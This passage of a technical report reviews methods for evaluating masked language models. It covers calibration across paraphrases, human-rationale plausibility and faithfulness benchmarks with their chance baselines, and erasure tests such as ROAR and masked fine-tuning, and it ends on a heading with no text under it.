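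They also tried a confidence measure that takes rewording into account. It uses five wordings, adds up the confidence from those that led to the chosen answer, and divides the sum by five. If three wordings give *Oslo* with 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and the other two give something else, the confidence is $2.4/5 = 0.48$. The table shows the average gaps in percentage points.

| Model | Type | Accuracy (%) | Gap, one wording | Gap, five wordings |
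|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | Encoder | 19.3 | 45.2 | 19.8 |
| OPT-350m | Autoregressive | 19.0 | 26.5 | 9.8 |
| ModernBERT-large | Encoder | 22.0 | 40.0 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Autoregressive | 21.6 | 24.7 | 8.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Autoregressive | 62.2 | 8.6 | 4.8 |

With a single wording, the encoders were far more overconfident than autoregressive models of similar accuracy. Kissling and colleagues think the main reason is pseudo-log-likelihood, the method BEAR uses to score sentences with encoders. This method counts the association between a subject and an answer twice, once with the subject hidden and once with the answer hidden, which would push the options' scores too far apart.

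Using five wordings reduced the gap for every model in the table. This was bound to help overconfident models to some extent, because dividing by five lowers confidence whenever the wordings disagree. Kissling and colleagues also tested agreement alone, using the share of wordings that gave the chosen answer as the model's confidence, but it was a poor guide to whether the answer was correct. They scored it by the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. BERT-base scored 0.338, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always stating a confidence of 0.5.

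### Stable answers from a stable heuristic

Agreement across paraphrases is a poor guide to how a model makes its predictions, because a heuristic can also be consistent. The program that always gives the most common answer is 100 percent consistent on ParaRel. A model that guesses birthplaces from the sound of a name would also do well, since the name stays the same in every paraphrase. BERT-large wrongly named Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger in all three wordings that Elazar and colleagues list.

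They also showed that training can make a model more consistent without improving its answers. They trained BERT-base to give similar predictions for paraphrases while continuing its masked-word training. On relations it had not trained on, consistency rose from 58 to 64 percent, and the share of facts it got right with every wording rose from 27 to 33 percent. Without the masked-word training, consistency reached 81 percent, but accuracy fell from 46 to 17 percent.

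Inconsistency is therefore more informative than consistency. If an answer changes with the wording, the model did not get it from a stored fact that it can retrieve under every wording, although it may have stored the fact in a form that only some wordings retrieve. If the answer stays the same, the model may have stored the fact or may be making the same guess each time.

Elazar and colleagues also examined BERT-large's final vectors at the blank. For capitals, where the model's answers were very consistent, the vectors still grouped mostly by wording rather than by country. Across relations, how strongly the vectors grouped was almost uncorrelated with how consistent the answers were. Only part of each vector seems to determine the answer, and comparing whole vectors doesn't reveal which part.

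## Accuracy and human-marked reasons measured side by side

Rewording a sentence can show that a model's answer is unstable, but not which words the model relied on. Shen and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu built a benchmark in 2022 to study that more directly. For each sentence with a blank, they recorded whether a model predicted the hidden word and how well its rationale, the words identified as important to its prediction, matched the words people had marked as relevant. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) had already combined human rationales with tests of faithfulness, which check whether a rationale reflects what the model relied on, but for tasks such as classifying film reviews. If models that predict masked words well also rely on the words people consider relevant, the Baidu benchmark should show it.

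### The sentences and their marked reasons

The benchmark covers five abilities, which Shen and colleagues call dimensions, in English and Chinese. Each item pairs an original sentence or short passage with a reworded version.

| Dimension | Example | Expected word | English pairs | Chinese pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | "Aeroflot's international fleet of 285 ____ is being repainted" | planes | 1,365 | 701 |
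| Semantics | "The city of Austin has a total ____ of 703.95 square kilometres" | area | 793 | 1,210 |
| Knowledge | "The country ____ is located directly to the east of Belgium" | Germany | 295 | 300 |
| Reasoning | "The man's eyes were stabbed by broken glass, then he went ____" | blind | 300 | 300 |
| Computation | A 4-foot tree grows 5 feet a year, so "It takes ____ years to be 29 feet" | 5 | 307 | 400 |

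Shen and colleagues adapted existing datasets. They turned quiz questions into statements by putting the answer in place of the question phrase, joined premises to their plausible causes or effects with words like *because* and *then*, and kept only arithmetic problems with at most two operations. In the knowledge and computation items, the blank replaces the answer to the original question. In the others, annotators blanked out a word with as few alternatives as possible. Three annotators then rated every blank, and the researchers kept a blank only if all three thought the expected word was the sole answer or among the three best.

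An answer can take several tokens, each with its own mask, and the prediction has to match it exactly. Long names are therefore hard to get right here, even for a model that has some information about them. LAMA avoided this difficulty by allowing only single-token answers.

Annotators saw the sentence and the expected word when they marked each rationale. Senior annotators then rated the rationale on a three-point scale for sufficiency (enough words to make the prediction) and a four-point scale for compactness (no unnecessary words). To pass, a rationale needed an average of 3.6 for compactness and 3 for sufficiency, so every rater had to be certain that the words were sufficient. Annotators corrected the rationales that failed, and the researchers discarded any that still failed after three rounds.

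Annotators did not have to mark all the evidence for a word. If either of two clues in a sentence would be enough, they may have marked only one, and a model that relied on the other would appear to have used the wrong evidence.

Annotators made the reworded versions in three ways, none of which should affect the answer. They added, removed or replaced a dispensable word (putting *unfortunately* in front of the sentence about the man's eyes), replaced an important word with a related one (*stabbed* with *pierced*), or changed the sentence structure ("the broken glass stabbed the man's eyes").

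### Agreement with the marked words

Shen and colleagues extracted the models' rationales with two saliency methods. One used the last layer's attention weights from the masked position, and the other used integrated gradients, with a row of padding symbols as the neutral input. For a sentence of $l$ tokens, they kept the $r \times l$ highest-scoring tokens, where $r$ is the average share of tokens that people marked in that dimension.

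They measured plausibility with a score called token F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's words that people also marked) and recall (the share of the marked words that the model's rationale contains). If $S_i^p$ is the model's rationale for sentence $i$ and $S_i^g$ the human one, then

$$P_i = \frac{|S_i^p \cap S_i^g|}{|S_i^p|}, \qquad R_i = \frac{|S_i^p \cap S_i^g|}{|S_i^g|}, \qquad \mathrm{F1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{2P_iR_i}{P_i + R_i}$$

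Suppose people mark *eyes*, *stabbed* and *glass*, and the method selects *stabbed*, *glass*, *he* and *went*. Precision is 2/4, recall is 2/3, and F1 is 0.57.

The main results are for the Chinese set, and the English results are in an appendix. The table below gives the Chinese results for BERT-base with attention. The paper reports no baseline, so the two right-hand columns were calculated for this report from the paper's formula and rationale lengths.

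| Dimension | Top-1 accuracy (%) | Share marked, $r$ | F1 | F1 if every word is selected | $(\mathrm{F1}-r)/(1-r)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 61.3 | 0.207 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Semantics | 43.9 | 0.271 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Knowledge | 7.2 | 0.515 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Reasoning | 20.5 | 0.434 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Computation | 1.1 | 0.545 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.21 |

These accuracies, like the others in the benchmark, are for encoder models published between 2018 and 2021 and don't indicate what newer models can do.

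BERT's F1 against the words people marked was highest on the knowledge items, where its accuracy was lowest. It got 7 percent of the knowledge blanks right with an F1 of 0.68, and 61 percent of the grammar blanks right with an F1 of 0.35. Luck may explain part of the difference in F1, because people marked about half the words in the knowledge items and only a fifth of those in the grammar items, and a marked word is much easier to hit by luck when there are more of them.

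The size of this effect follows from the formula. If people mark $g$ of $l$ words and a method selects $k$ at random, the expected overlap is $kg/l$. F1 for one sentence equals twice the overlap divided by $k + g$. When both select the same share, so that $k = g = rl$, the overlap is $r^2l$ and F1 comes to

$$\frac{2r^2l}{2rl} = r$$

A random choice of words would therefore score about 0.21 on grammar and 0.52 on knowledge. If humans marked a share $r$ of the words, selecting every word gives a precision of $r$, a recall of 1 and an F1 of $2r/(1+r)$. That uninformative explanation would match or beat BERT's attention in four dimensions and fall just short in grammar. The benchmark rules it out by fixing the number of words, but it shows that an explanation can reach an F1 of 0.68 without identifying which words matter.

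The last column rescales F1 so that random choice scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1, which removes most of the difference between the dimensions. Four of the five values lie between 0.16 and 0.21, while accuracy in the same four ranges from 1 to 61 percent. Knowledge still has the highest value, despite its low accuracy. Five dimensions are too few to establish a trend, but these figures give no sign that agreement with people rises with accuracy.

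Shen and colleagues concluded that plausibility was far from satisfactory, especially where rationales were short. The lower scores for short rationales mostly reflect a lower chance level. Grammar has the shortest rationales, yet after rescaling for chance it scores slightly higher than semantics and reasoning.

The rescaling is only approximate, because the number of marked words varies between sentences while the method always selects the same share. If people mark 10 percent of the words in half the sentences and 30 percent in the other half, and the method always selects 20 percent, random choice scores 0.19 instead of 0.20, and the best possible choice scores only 0.73. The rescaled values may therefore understate the agreement somewhat. They can also drop below zero, as in the English computation items, where people marked 59.7 percent of the words and BERT-base's attention scored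 0.57.

### Larger models, more correct answers, less agreement

Comparing two sizes of the same model avoids the problem of chance, because the sentences and the number of selected words stay the same. The table shows top-1 accuracy in percent, followed by F1 with attention. The results for ERNIE, Baidu's own encoder, are for Chinese, and those for RoBERTa are for English.

| Dimension | ERNIE-base | ERNIE-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
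|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 64.3 / 0.50 | 67.7 / 0.40 | 59.5 / 0.55 | 72.0 / 0.53 |
| Semantics | 50.6 / 0.49 | 53.0 / 0.41 | 62.7 / 0.44 | 73.6 / 0.43 |
| Knowledge | 4.5 / 0.71 | 4.3 / 0.71 | 2.9 / 0.58 | 5.1 / 0.55 |
| Reasoning | 25.0 / 0.66 | 30.5 / 0.54 | 29.7 / 0.63 | 40.5 / 0.56 |
| Computation | 0.3 / 0.69 | 0.5 / 0.66 | 1.1 / 0.62 | 2.0 / 0.58 |

The larger ERNIE was more accurate on grammar, semantics and reasoning, but its rationales agreed less with the human ones on all three. In English, the larger RoBERTa had higher accuracy and lower F1 in every dimension. With integrated gradients, F1 also fell or stayed the same in every dimension for both models. BERT was an exception in English, where its larger version was more accurate at reasoning and its rationales also agreed more with the human ones (0.59 against 0.53).

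The larger models may have relied on words other than those the annotators marked, or the saliency methods may work less well on larger networks. F1 can't separate these possibilities because it measures a model and a saliency method together. On Chinese grammar, for example, ERNIE-base scored 0.50 with attention and 0.38 with integrated gradients, although its predictions were the same.

Accuracy can also change while F1 stays nearly the same. When annotators changed the structure of the Chinese semantics sentences, RoBERTa-base's accuracy fell from 47.0 to 31.7 percent, but F1 fell only slightly, from 0.338 to 0.324. On the reasoning sentences, accuracy fell from 26.1 to 15.9 percent, while F1 rose slightly, from 0.483 to 0.503. If the model's accuracy depended on attending to the words people marked, F1 should have fallen with it.

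### Stable rankings as a test of faithfulness

F1 measures plausibility. To measure faithfulness, Shen and colleagues tested whether a model's rationale stayed the same when annotators reworded the sentence. This resembles the consistency tests for answers, but it compares explanations. The reasoning is that a harmless rewording should not change how the model decides, so a faithful explanation should not change either.

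Their main measure is mean average precision, or MAP, which they took from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *DuTrust*, a Baidu dataset for sentiment analysis. The saliency method ranks the words of both versions by importance. For each $i$, MAP takes the $i$ highest-ranked words of each version and computes the share that they have in common, then averages these shares. When no word occurs twice, the formula is equivalent to

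$$\mathrm{MAP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|X^p_{1:i} \cap X^o_{1:i}|}{i}$$

where $X^o_{1:i}$ contains the top $i$ words of the original and $X^p_{1:i}$ those of the reworded version, which has $n$ words. If the original ranking is *stabbed, glass, eyes, went* and the new one is *glass, stabbed, eyes, went*, the shares are 0, 1, 1 and 1, so MAP is 0.75.

On the Chinese set, BERT-base scored between 0.73 and 0.85 with attention and between 0.55 and 0.76 with integrated gradients. Shen and colleagues concluded that all the models had relatively strong faithfulness. They again give no chance level, but it is easy to derive. If both rankings contain the same $n$ words in random order, the top $i$ words of each have $i^2/n$ words in common on average, which is a share of $i/n$. The expected score is

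$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{i}{n} = \frac{n+1}{2n}$$

or 0.525 for twenty words. ERNIE-large with integrated gradients scored 0.56 on grammar, 0.51 on semantics and knowledge, and 0.47 on reasoning. By this standard, its rankings before and after rewording were hardly more alike than two random ones. Only its score of 0.68 on computation was clearly higher.

This comparison assumes that the lists contain all the words of the sentence, as the paper's definition implies. But Shen and colleagues report that MAP rises when they extract longer rationales, which could not happen with complete lists. If they compared only the top share $r$ of each ranking, random order would give about $r/2$, or between 0.10 and 0.27, and ERNIE-large would be well above chance. Some English scores are as low as 0.38, which also fits the shorter lists better. The definition doesn't settle which lists they used,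 so a MAP of 0.5 can mean either almost no consistency, if the lists were complete, or a fair amount, if they were shorter.

The reported correlations between importance scores before and after rewording range from 0.67 to 0.96 on the Chinese set. These averages include only pairs with a statistically significant correlation. In a sentence of twenty tokens, a correlation must be at least about 0.44 to be significant, so the averages exclude the pairs with the least consistent explanations.

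### Why a consistent explanation can be wrong

Even a MAP far above chance would not establish faithfulness, because a method that ignores the model can also score high. One such method ranks words from left to right. The sentence about the man's eyes has eleven visible words, and *stabbed* is the fifth. If an annotator replaces it with *pierced*, all the other words keep their rank, and the method's MAP is 0.91, higher than any of BERT-base's averages on the Chinese set.

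A perfectly faithful method could score worse. Suppose the model depends mainly on the verb, and the method correctly ranks *stabbed* first in the original sentence and *pierced* first in the altered one. Because *pierced* does not occur in the original, every comparison in the formula is one match short, and MAP is only 0.73 even if the other ten words keep their order. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the rationale changes when annotators replace an important word, but MAP still counts the change as inconsistency.

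*Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) notes that a system giving the same explanation for every input would be perfectly stable, however wrong the explanation was. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, stability tests assume that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. They consider this assumption more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it, because one clear failure counts against a method, while a proof would require checking an enormous number of inputs.

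*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that robust explanations should help researchers find faithful ones, because insights that hold across several interpretations are more likely to reflect the model. This seems right as long as another test rules out explanations that are stable for trivial reasons. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) studies one possible test, which checks whether an explanation responds to the parameters of the network's layers, and the left-to-right rule would fail it. The paper treats passing as necessary for faithfulness and lists other criteria that still need testing, including whether similar inputs get similar explanations.

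Stable but implausible explanations also occur in practice. *A Fine-grained Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Neural NLP* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) applied the same two measures to sentiment analysis, sentence similarity and reading comprehension. On Chinese reading comprehension, the attention weights of an LSTM were consistent, with a MAP of 0.80, but rarely picked out the words people had marked, with an F1 of 0.03. People had marked about 10 percent of the words, so choosing words at random would have agreed with them better.

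Wang and colleagues also ran erasure tests for two of the tasks. On English sentiment, RoBERTa-large with attention had the highest MAP of the nine combinations of model and method, but the lowest F1 and the worst results on both erasure scores. The researchers suggest that the erasure scores are inaccurate for attention. It is at least as likely that attention scored high on MAP because its weights were stable, whether or not the prediction depended on them.

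Such conflicts also arise with measures other than MAP. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that three common measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. They argue that the measures test different claims about a model, so anyone who chooses one has to justify it for their purpose. Their framework for comparing measures also requires each one to use the model's own output scores. MAP compares two lists of words and never uses the output, so it would fall outside the framework.

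### Right and wrong predictions

Shen and colleagues had the data to check whether a model's rationale is closer to the human one when it fills the blank correctly, but they averaged F1 over all predictions, right and wrong. On the Chinese knowledge items, about 93 percent of BERT-base's predictions were wrong, so its F1 of 0.68 there almost entirely reflects how its attention was distributed when it was wrong.

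The benchmark measures accuracy and agreement with human-marked reasons on the same sentences, but the averages don't show whether the two go together from one sentence to the next. The knowledge score of 0.68 could come from an F1 of 0 for correct predictions and 0.73 for wrong ones, or from 1 for correct predictions and 0.66 for wrong ones. In grammar, where most predictions were right, F1 for the correct ones could still be anything from 0 to 0.57.

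When a prediction is wrong, it isn't clear what agreement with the human-marked reason would mean. People marked *285* as the reason for *planes*. If a model predicts *aircraft*, *285* may still be a good reason, but if it predicts *pilot*, a faithful rationale might have to be something else. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that evaluations based on the correct answers favour what people think a model should do, and that wrong predictions need explaining as much as right ones. Attention weights have a further problem, because the network computes them before it ranks the vocabulary, so the rationale they give is the same whichever word it is meant to justify.

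Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, had already addressed this problem for agreement tests. They studied three autoregressive models: an LSTM, a related network called a QRNN, and a Transformer, the type of network used in BERT and the GPT models. They replaced each model's output layer with one that predicts only whether the next verb is singular or plural, or the next pronoun masculine or feminine. This excludes other reasons for choosing a word from the explanation. In "At the polling station people ____", for example, *polling station* helps to predict *vote*, but not its plural form.

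They then divided the nouns before the blank into cues, which match the expected word in number or gender, and attractors, which don't. When the model predicted the expected form, an explanation passed if its highest-scoring noun was a cue. When the model predicted the other form, the explanation passed only if that noun was an attractor.

The table shows the percentage of explanations that passed for newspaper sentences in which the models had to predict whether a verb was singular or plural. SmoothGrad is a saliency method that adds random noise to several copies of the input and averages the resulting gradients, which measure how sensitive the prediction is to each word.

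| Model and method | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Random importance scores | 54.6 | 45.4 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 85.6 | 57.1 |
| Transformer, plain gradient | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| Transformer, SmoothGrad | 85.1 | 73.7 |
| Transformer, integrated gradients | 74.1 | 65.2 |

For the LSTM, integrated gradients passed 81.6 percent of the time overall, mostly because the model was usually right. When the model was wrong, the explanations were only about twelve points better than random scores. An average like the one Shen and colleagues report would hide this difference.

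The direction of the difference varied. On artificial sentences such as "the consultant that loves the parents ____", the Transformer's integrated gradients passed 78.6 percent of the time when the prediction was correct and 94.0 percent when it was wrong. The attractor is usually the nearest noun in these sentences, so a method that always highlighted the nearest noun would pass 86 percent of the time on wrong predictions and 14 percent on correct ones. Ding and Koehn score correct and wrong predictions separately, so readers can spot such a rule immediately.

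The consistency test replaced nouns with others of the same gender, so that "The nun bought the son a gift because" became "The woman bought the boy a gift because", and measured the correlation between the importance scores of the two versions. On such sentences, the QRNN's plain gradient gave explanations that were more consistent than SmoothGrad's but less plausible to people. It passed the plausibility test 24 percent of the time, when chance was 50 percent, and its scores had a correlation of 0.57. SmoothGrad passed 79 percent of the time, with correlations of about 0.2.

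In another test, Ding and Koehn trained a smaller network to imitate each model and compared their explanations. These agreed less than explanations of reworded sentences did, and much less for the LSTM and QRNN, although the smaller network had only one layer fewer. Ding and Koehn recommend trusting an explanation only if its method does well on both plausibility and consistency, and checking each model separately. This is sensible as a minimum, but a method could still pass both tests without being faithful if it always highlighted the grammatical subject, whatever the model had used.

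In one example, after the words "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery", the small Transformer correctly predicted a singular verb. All three saliency methods gave the highest score to a singular noun other than the subject, *fact*. If they were right, the model had reached the correct form through the wrong noun. An annotator would have marked *fact*, so the explanation would have scored as a failure on F1, even though it may have shown how the model made its prediction.

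### Later benchmarks

Later studies have kept both kinds of measure but mostly applied them to other tasks. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (2024) asks chatbot-type models to name the words behind their classifications, then evaluates their answers by comparing them with human rationales and by masking the named words. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) makes a similar comparison. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) still uses token F1, and argues that agreement with people can be desirable in itself, even if the rationale doesn't fully match the network's reasoning. That argument is fair when the purpose is to point readers to the relevant part of a text, but not when it is to find out why the model made its prediction.

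*Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (2023) criticises tests of language models like Ding and Koehn's because the experimenter has to decide in advance which words should matter. It proposes identifying the relevant context from the data instead.

Some work has gone back to measuring accuracy alone. *Explaining Black-box Language Models with Knowledge Probing Systems* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents its method as a way of explaining models after training. The method generates multiple-choice questions about background knowledge that a text leaves unstated, such as that reading involves a reader, and counts how many the model answers correctly. On the largest test set, BERT scored 32.9 percent and ERNIE 22.4 percent, both below the 34.4 percent for random guessing. The questions identify knowledge that the models fail to apply, but the method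 uses no rationales, human or extracted, so the scores can't explain the failures.

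## Testing explanations by hiding the words they name

If a prediction depends on certain words, hiding them should make it worse. In an erasure test, the tester hides the words that a saliency method ranks as most important, measures how much the model's performance drops, and compares that with the drop from hiding the same number of random words. The test doesn't rely on anyone's judgment of which words ought to matter, so it measures an explanation's faithfulness to the model rather than its plausibility to people.

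Testers need the random comparison because hiding almost any words lowers a model's accuracy somewhat. In an invented example, a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative gets 94 percent right. Hiding a random quarter of the words lowers this to 88 percent, and hiding the highest-ranked quarter lowers it to 70 percent. The larger drop shows that the highest-ranked words affect the model's labels more than the average word does.

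### Missing words and strange inputs

A model may also fail on a masked text because its training included no text like it. BERT-type models usually train with 12 or 15 percent of the tokens masked, which is two or three in a passage of twenty, while a full erasure test hides all twenty by the end. The problem is worse for classifiers, because developers usually build them by training a masked-word model further on labelled texts without masks (fine-tuning), after which the model may no longer handle the mask symbol sensibly.

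Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, found clear evidence that masks can mislead a model as well as hide information from it. When every word is masked, only the length of the text is left, so a classifier should do about as well as one that always gives the most common label. The models they fine-tuned in the ordinary way did worse. Missing information can't explain a score below this baseline, so the masks themselves must have misled the models.

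Comparing with random masking removes part of the problem, because both versions of the text contain the same number of masks. But a saliency method that tends to pick neighbouring words leaves long runs of masks, which may confuse a model more than scattered ones. The method would then look faithful because it produces stranger texts.

### Retraining on erased inputs

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR (Remove and Retrain). The tester hides the supposedly important words throughout the dataset and trains a new model on what is left. Masked texts are normal for this new model, so if it does badly, the hidden words probably carry information that the remaining words don't.

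Madsen and colleagues list several drawbacks. The tester must train a new model for every masking rate, so ten rates with five repetitions each take fifty training runs for one saliency method on one dataset. The results also describe the retrained models, not the original model whose predictions needed explaining.

Retraining can also leak the correct label, because the method chose which words to hide by explaining that label. Suppose it hides the praise in positive reviews and the complaints in negative ones. A review with only complaints left is then probably positive, and the new model can learn this pattern.

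Redundant words cause another problem. If a review contains both *wonderful* and *loved*, the original model may have relied on *wonderful*, but a model retrained without that word can learn to use *loved*. Its accuracy stays high, so an explanation that named *wonderful* looks wrong. In 2022 Madsen and colleagues reduced this problem by hiding a few words at a time and recalculating the importance scores after each step, but they still had to retrain the model.

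### Training a model to expect masks

The 2024 paper avoids repeated retraining by preparing the model for the test during fine-tuning. Half of the texts in each batch stay intact. In the others, the procedure hides tokens at a rate chosen at random for each text, between 0 and 100 percent. LLaDA's training also hides tokens this way, but here the model learns to predict the text's label instead of the hidden words.

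Madsen and colleagues tested this masked fine-tuning on two sizes of RoBERTa, with 16 classification datasets and five training runs (seeds) for each. With half the batch masked, accuracy on intact texts did not fall on average, and the models reached the expected baseline on texts with every word hidden, although training took about twice as many passes through the data. Masking every text in the batch reduced accuracy on intact texts and often made training unstable.

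Doing well at 0 and 100 percent doesn't guarantee that the masked texts in between are familiar, especially when a saliency method has chosen the masks. The researchers therefore applied a statistical check called MaSF. It works as follows:

1. The check runs the model on validation texts, masked at random as in training, and records the largest value that each component of each layer's vectors takes in each text. This shows which values are normal.
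2. For a test text masked according to an explanation, it calculates how unusual each of these values is.
3. It combines the thousands of results into one p-value, the probability of a result at least this unusual if the text were of the familiar kind. The calculation corrects for the number of comparisons.

After masked fine-tuning, masked texts consistently passed the check, except in a few datasets when every word was hidden. Madsen and colleagues attribute those failures to the check itself, because its first step included very few fully masked texts. After ordinary fine-tuning, masked texts often failed. A low p-value is good evidence that a text is unusual for the model, but a high one can't prove that it is typical.

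### The area between two curves

The erasure test hides the 10 percent of tokens with the highest importance scores, recalculates the scores for the masked text, hides another 10 percent, and repeats until every token is hidden. Recalculating helps with overlapping cues such as *quack* and *waddle*, because one may seem unimportant until the other is hidden.

Plotting accuracy against the share of hidden tokens gives one curve for the explanation and another for random masking. The faithfulness score is the area between them. If $b_i$ is the accuracy with random masking at step $i$, $p_i$ the accuracy with the explanation's masking, and $x_i$ the share hidden, then

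$$\mathrm{ACU} = \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}(x_{i+1}-x_i)\big[(b_i-p_i)+(b_{i+1}-p_{i+1})\big]$$

To extend the invented example, suppose the tester hides 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the words. Accuracy is 94, 88, 78, 64 and 50 percent with random masking, and 94, 70, 58, 52 and 50 percent with the explanation's masking. The gaps are 0, 18, 20, 12 and 0 points. The area is 12.5, which means accuracy is on average 12.5 points lower with the explanation's masking than with random masking.

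The table gives the scores for the smaller RoBERTa on SST2, a dataset of short texts labelled positive or negative. A signed ranking puts words that support the label first and words that count against it last. An absolute ranking orders words only by the size of their effect.

| Method | Signed | Absolute |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 56.4 | – |
| Leave-one-out | 51.6 | 16.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.8 | 13.7 |
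| Gradient | – | 12.2 |
| Input times gradient | −3.7 | 7.1 |

Leave-one-out hides one word at a time. Input times gradient multiplies the input by the gradient, which is the output's sensitivity to a tiny change in the input. Beam search looks for the masking order that does the most damage, keeping the ten best partial orders at each step.

A negative score means that hiding the highest-ranked words did less harm than hiding random ones. On SST2, signed input times gradient ranked words worse than random choice would. The 95 percent confidence interval for its score runs from −5.3 to −2.2, so differences between training runs are unlikely to account for the result. Ignoring the signs raised the score to 7.1, which suggests that the sizes of the word scores contain some information about importance and the signs are misleading. On bAbI-2, an artificial question-answering dataset, the signed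 version scored 19.7, so a method that fails on one dataset can pass on another.

The scores at the top of the table are surprisingly high. Madsen and colleagues also report each area relative to the best result possible for an absolute ranking, and those figures imply that accuracy averaged about 80 percent with random masking and 25 percent with beam search. A classifier that had only lost its evidence would fall to about 50 percent. Accuracy can fall further because a signed ranking hides the evidence for the correct label first and leaves the evidence against it, which can lead the classifier to predict the wrong label. With *loved* hidden in "The acting is dull but I loved it", the remaining words suggest a negative review. Signed and absolute scores are therefore not directly comparable, as the researchers acknowledge.

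Beam search also has an advantage over the other methods because it optimises the quantity that the test measures. Leave-one-out has a similar but smaller advantage, since it too hides words and checks how much this harms the model's predictions. Beam search's high score is therefore not independent evidence that it gives the right explanation. Madsen and colleagues treat the advantage as a strength, which it is if an important word is defined as one whose removal harms the predictions. Beam search is slow, needing up to about 4,000 runs of the model for a text of 20 tokens, and the researchers could not use it on their datasets with long texts.

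The results apply only to models trained to cope with missing words. That training may lead a model to spread its reliance over more of the text, so an explanation that passes here could still be wrong for an ordinarily trained RoBERTa. Madsen and colleagues could not check this, because the erasure test isn't valid for the ordinary model. They recommend deploying the same model that passed the test, which is reasonable for a new system but doesn't help explain an existing one.

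All 16 datasets also involve choosing a label for a text. To adapt the test to word prediction, a researcher would keep one blank fixed, hide the other words in order of importance, and track the probability of the expected word. BERT would need further training at high masking rates first.

### Hiding a second word

Hiding just two words asks less of the model, and Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, did this with BERT's original masked-word task. Their method hides a word $x_i$ and records BERT's vector at the blank. It then hides another word $x_j$ as well and measures how far the vector at the first blank moves:

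$$f(x_i, x_j) = d\big(H(x \setminus \{x_i\})_i,\; H(x \setminus \{x_i, x_j\})_i\big)$$

Here $H(\cdot)_i$ is the vector at position $i$ and $d$ is the distance between two vectors. In "Chickens cackle and ducks quack", the influence of *quack* on *ducks* is the distance between two BERT vectors for the hidden word *ducks*, one computed with *quack* visible and the other with *quack* hidden. Repeating this for every pair of words gives a table of influences. Like the agreement test, the method needs no trained probe.

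Wu and colleagues used these tables to build dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on, called its head. The next table shows the percentage of words that had the same head in these trees as in the linguists' trees, for 1,000 sentences from the PUD collection and 7,422 short sentences from WSJ10.

| Source of the tree | PUD | WSJ10 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, distance between vectors | 41.7 | 58.6 |
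| BERT, change in the original word's probability | 34.1 | 52.7 |
| Always choosing the next word as head | 35.0 | 49.5 |
| BERT with random weights, distance between vectors | 10.2 | 16.9 |

The trained network does far better than the random one, so its vectors reflect something it learned about how words relate. But it beats the next-word rule by only 7 to 9 points, and Wu and colleagues concede that the relations it has learned are mostly simple and local. They also gave every method the root of each tree. When they ignored the direction of the links, the advantage on PUD grew to 12 points, because some differences between BERT's trees and the linguists' trees are matters of convention. In "on Sunday", BERT's tree makes *on* the head, while the linguists' tree makes *Sunday* the head.

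The second row matters more for explaining predictions. When Wu and colleagues measured influence by the change in the hidden word's probability, the trees were slightly worse than the next-word rule on PUD. Much of the grammatical structure therefore appears in changes to the vectors that don't show up clearly in the probability of the correct word. Wu and colleagues say their findings prove that BERT has learned its own syntax. The results support the claim that BERT's internal states are sensitive to syntax, but they don't establish that BERT uses anything like a tree to fill in a blank, because the parsing algorithm returns a tree for any table of influences.

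### The dispute over attention

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace argued that attention weights do not show which words mattered to a prediction. If they did, masking would be unnecessary. Jain and Wallace found little correlation between the ranking of words by attention and the rankings by gradients and leave-one-out. They also found that very different attention weights could often produce nearly the same prediction, so the weights a model used could not be the only explanation of its output.

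Wiegreffe and Pinter replied later that year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They argued that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what one means by an explanation, and that a model's attention weights can be informative even if other weights would give the same output. A model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so a fair test has to consider the whole model rather than change those weights alone.

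According to Madsen and colleagues, Jain and Wallace acknowledged that the correlation argument treats the other methods as a standard, even though those methods may be unfaithful too. The erasure scores for SST2 support this concern, since leave-one-out and some gradient methods scored very differently on the same model. If attention disagrees with a method that does worse than chance, the disagreement is little evidence against attention.

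Whether attention weights faithfully explain a model's predictions remains unsettled. Madsen and colleagues report that later work, including tests with planted cues, found that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, but their own nine measures did not include attention. Shen and colleagues found that attention agreed with human rationales better than integrated gradients did, but this agreement is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness. It is therefore sensible to treat attention weights as a guess about which words matter and to test that guess on the model in question.

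### Are masks normal input for diffusion models?

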